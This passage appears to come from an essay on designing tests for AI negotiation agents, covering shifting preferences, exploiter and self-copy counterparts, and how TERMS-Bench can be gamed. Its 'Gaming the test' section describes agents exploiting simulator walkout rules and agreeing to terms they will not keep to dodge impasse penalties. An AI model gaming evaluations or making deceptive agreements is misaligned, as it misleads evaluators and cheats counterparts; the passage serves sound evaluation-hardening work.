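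The same benchmark changes customers' preferences partway through. A similar change would also be useful in tests of firmness, because an agent that has learned to be tough with one kind of counterpart should be able to stop being tough when the next one is different.

Two special counterparts would help test whether an agent is too soft or too firm. The first, an exploiter, would practise against the agent to learn when it concedes, then wait for that moment. An agent that does well against ordinary counterparts but very badly against the exploiter is probably too soft or too predictable. The second, a copy of the agent, would reveal whether it is too firm, as a copy did for HardHeaded, the 2011 tournament winner.

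Distance from the best response is the wrong measure when copies bargain with each other, though. Two flexible delegates who split the surplus equally would each fall 0.2 short of the best response, because either could have earned 0.7 by being firm. Measuring what the pair earns together avoids penalising them for cooperating.

### Gaming the test

An agent trained on a simulator can learn the simulator's quirks. The counterparts in TERMS-Bench never walk away during the first four of ten rounds, and later they do so only if the agent's latest offer is worse than their limit. So an extreme first offer never causes an immediate walkout, and a stingy offer within the counterpart's limit never causes one at all. People do walk away over extreme first offers, and many buyers in the factory experiment turned down deals that would have benefited them. A model tuned to TERMS-Bench could come close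 to the reference policy and still be too firm for human counterparts.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with Amazon prices, the ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two versions. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the artificial prices, but it may still depend on the artificial counterpart, which followed the same rules in both versions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites researchers who tried to reproduce another negotiation benchmark and found that results can depend on the choice of model and the software configuration.

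An evaluator can make the test harder to game by keeping some counterparts secret, replacing them regularly and changing their walk-away rules between tests. An agent whose score drops sharply against a new set has probably learned the old one. The evaluator should also check that both sides carry out each contract. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the penalty for impasse by agreeing to terms it won't keep, like the GPT-5.6 Sol customers who withheld the last payment.

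People are the hardest counterparts to simulate and the most expensive to test with. An evaluator could run a few cells with people, choosing those where the simulator rewards firmness most, and check whether they accept, bargain or leave at the rates the simulator assumes. If they leave more often than assumed, the evaluator can correct the simulator and recalculate the best responses before anyone uses the scores to train an agent.
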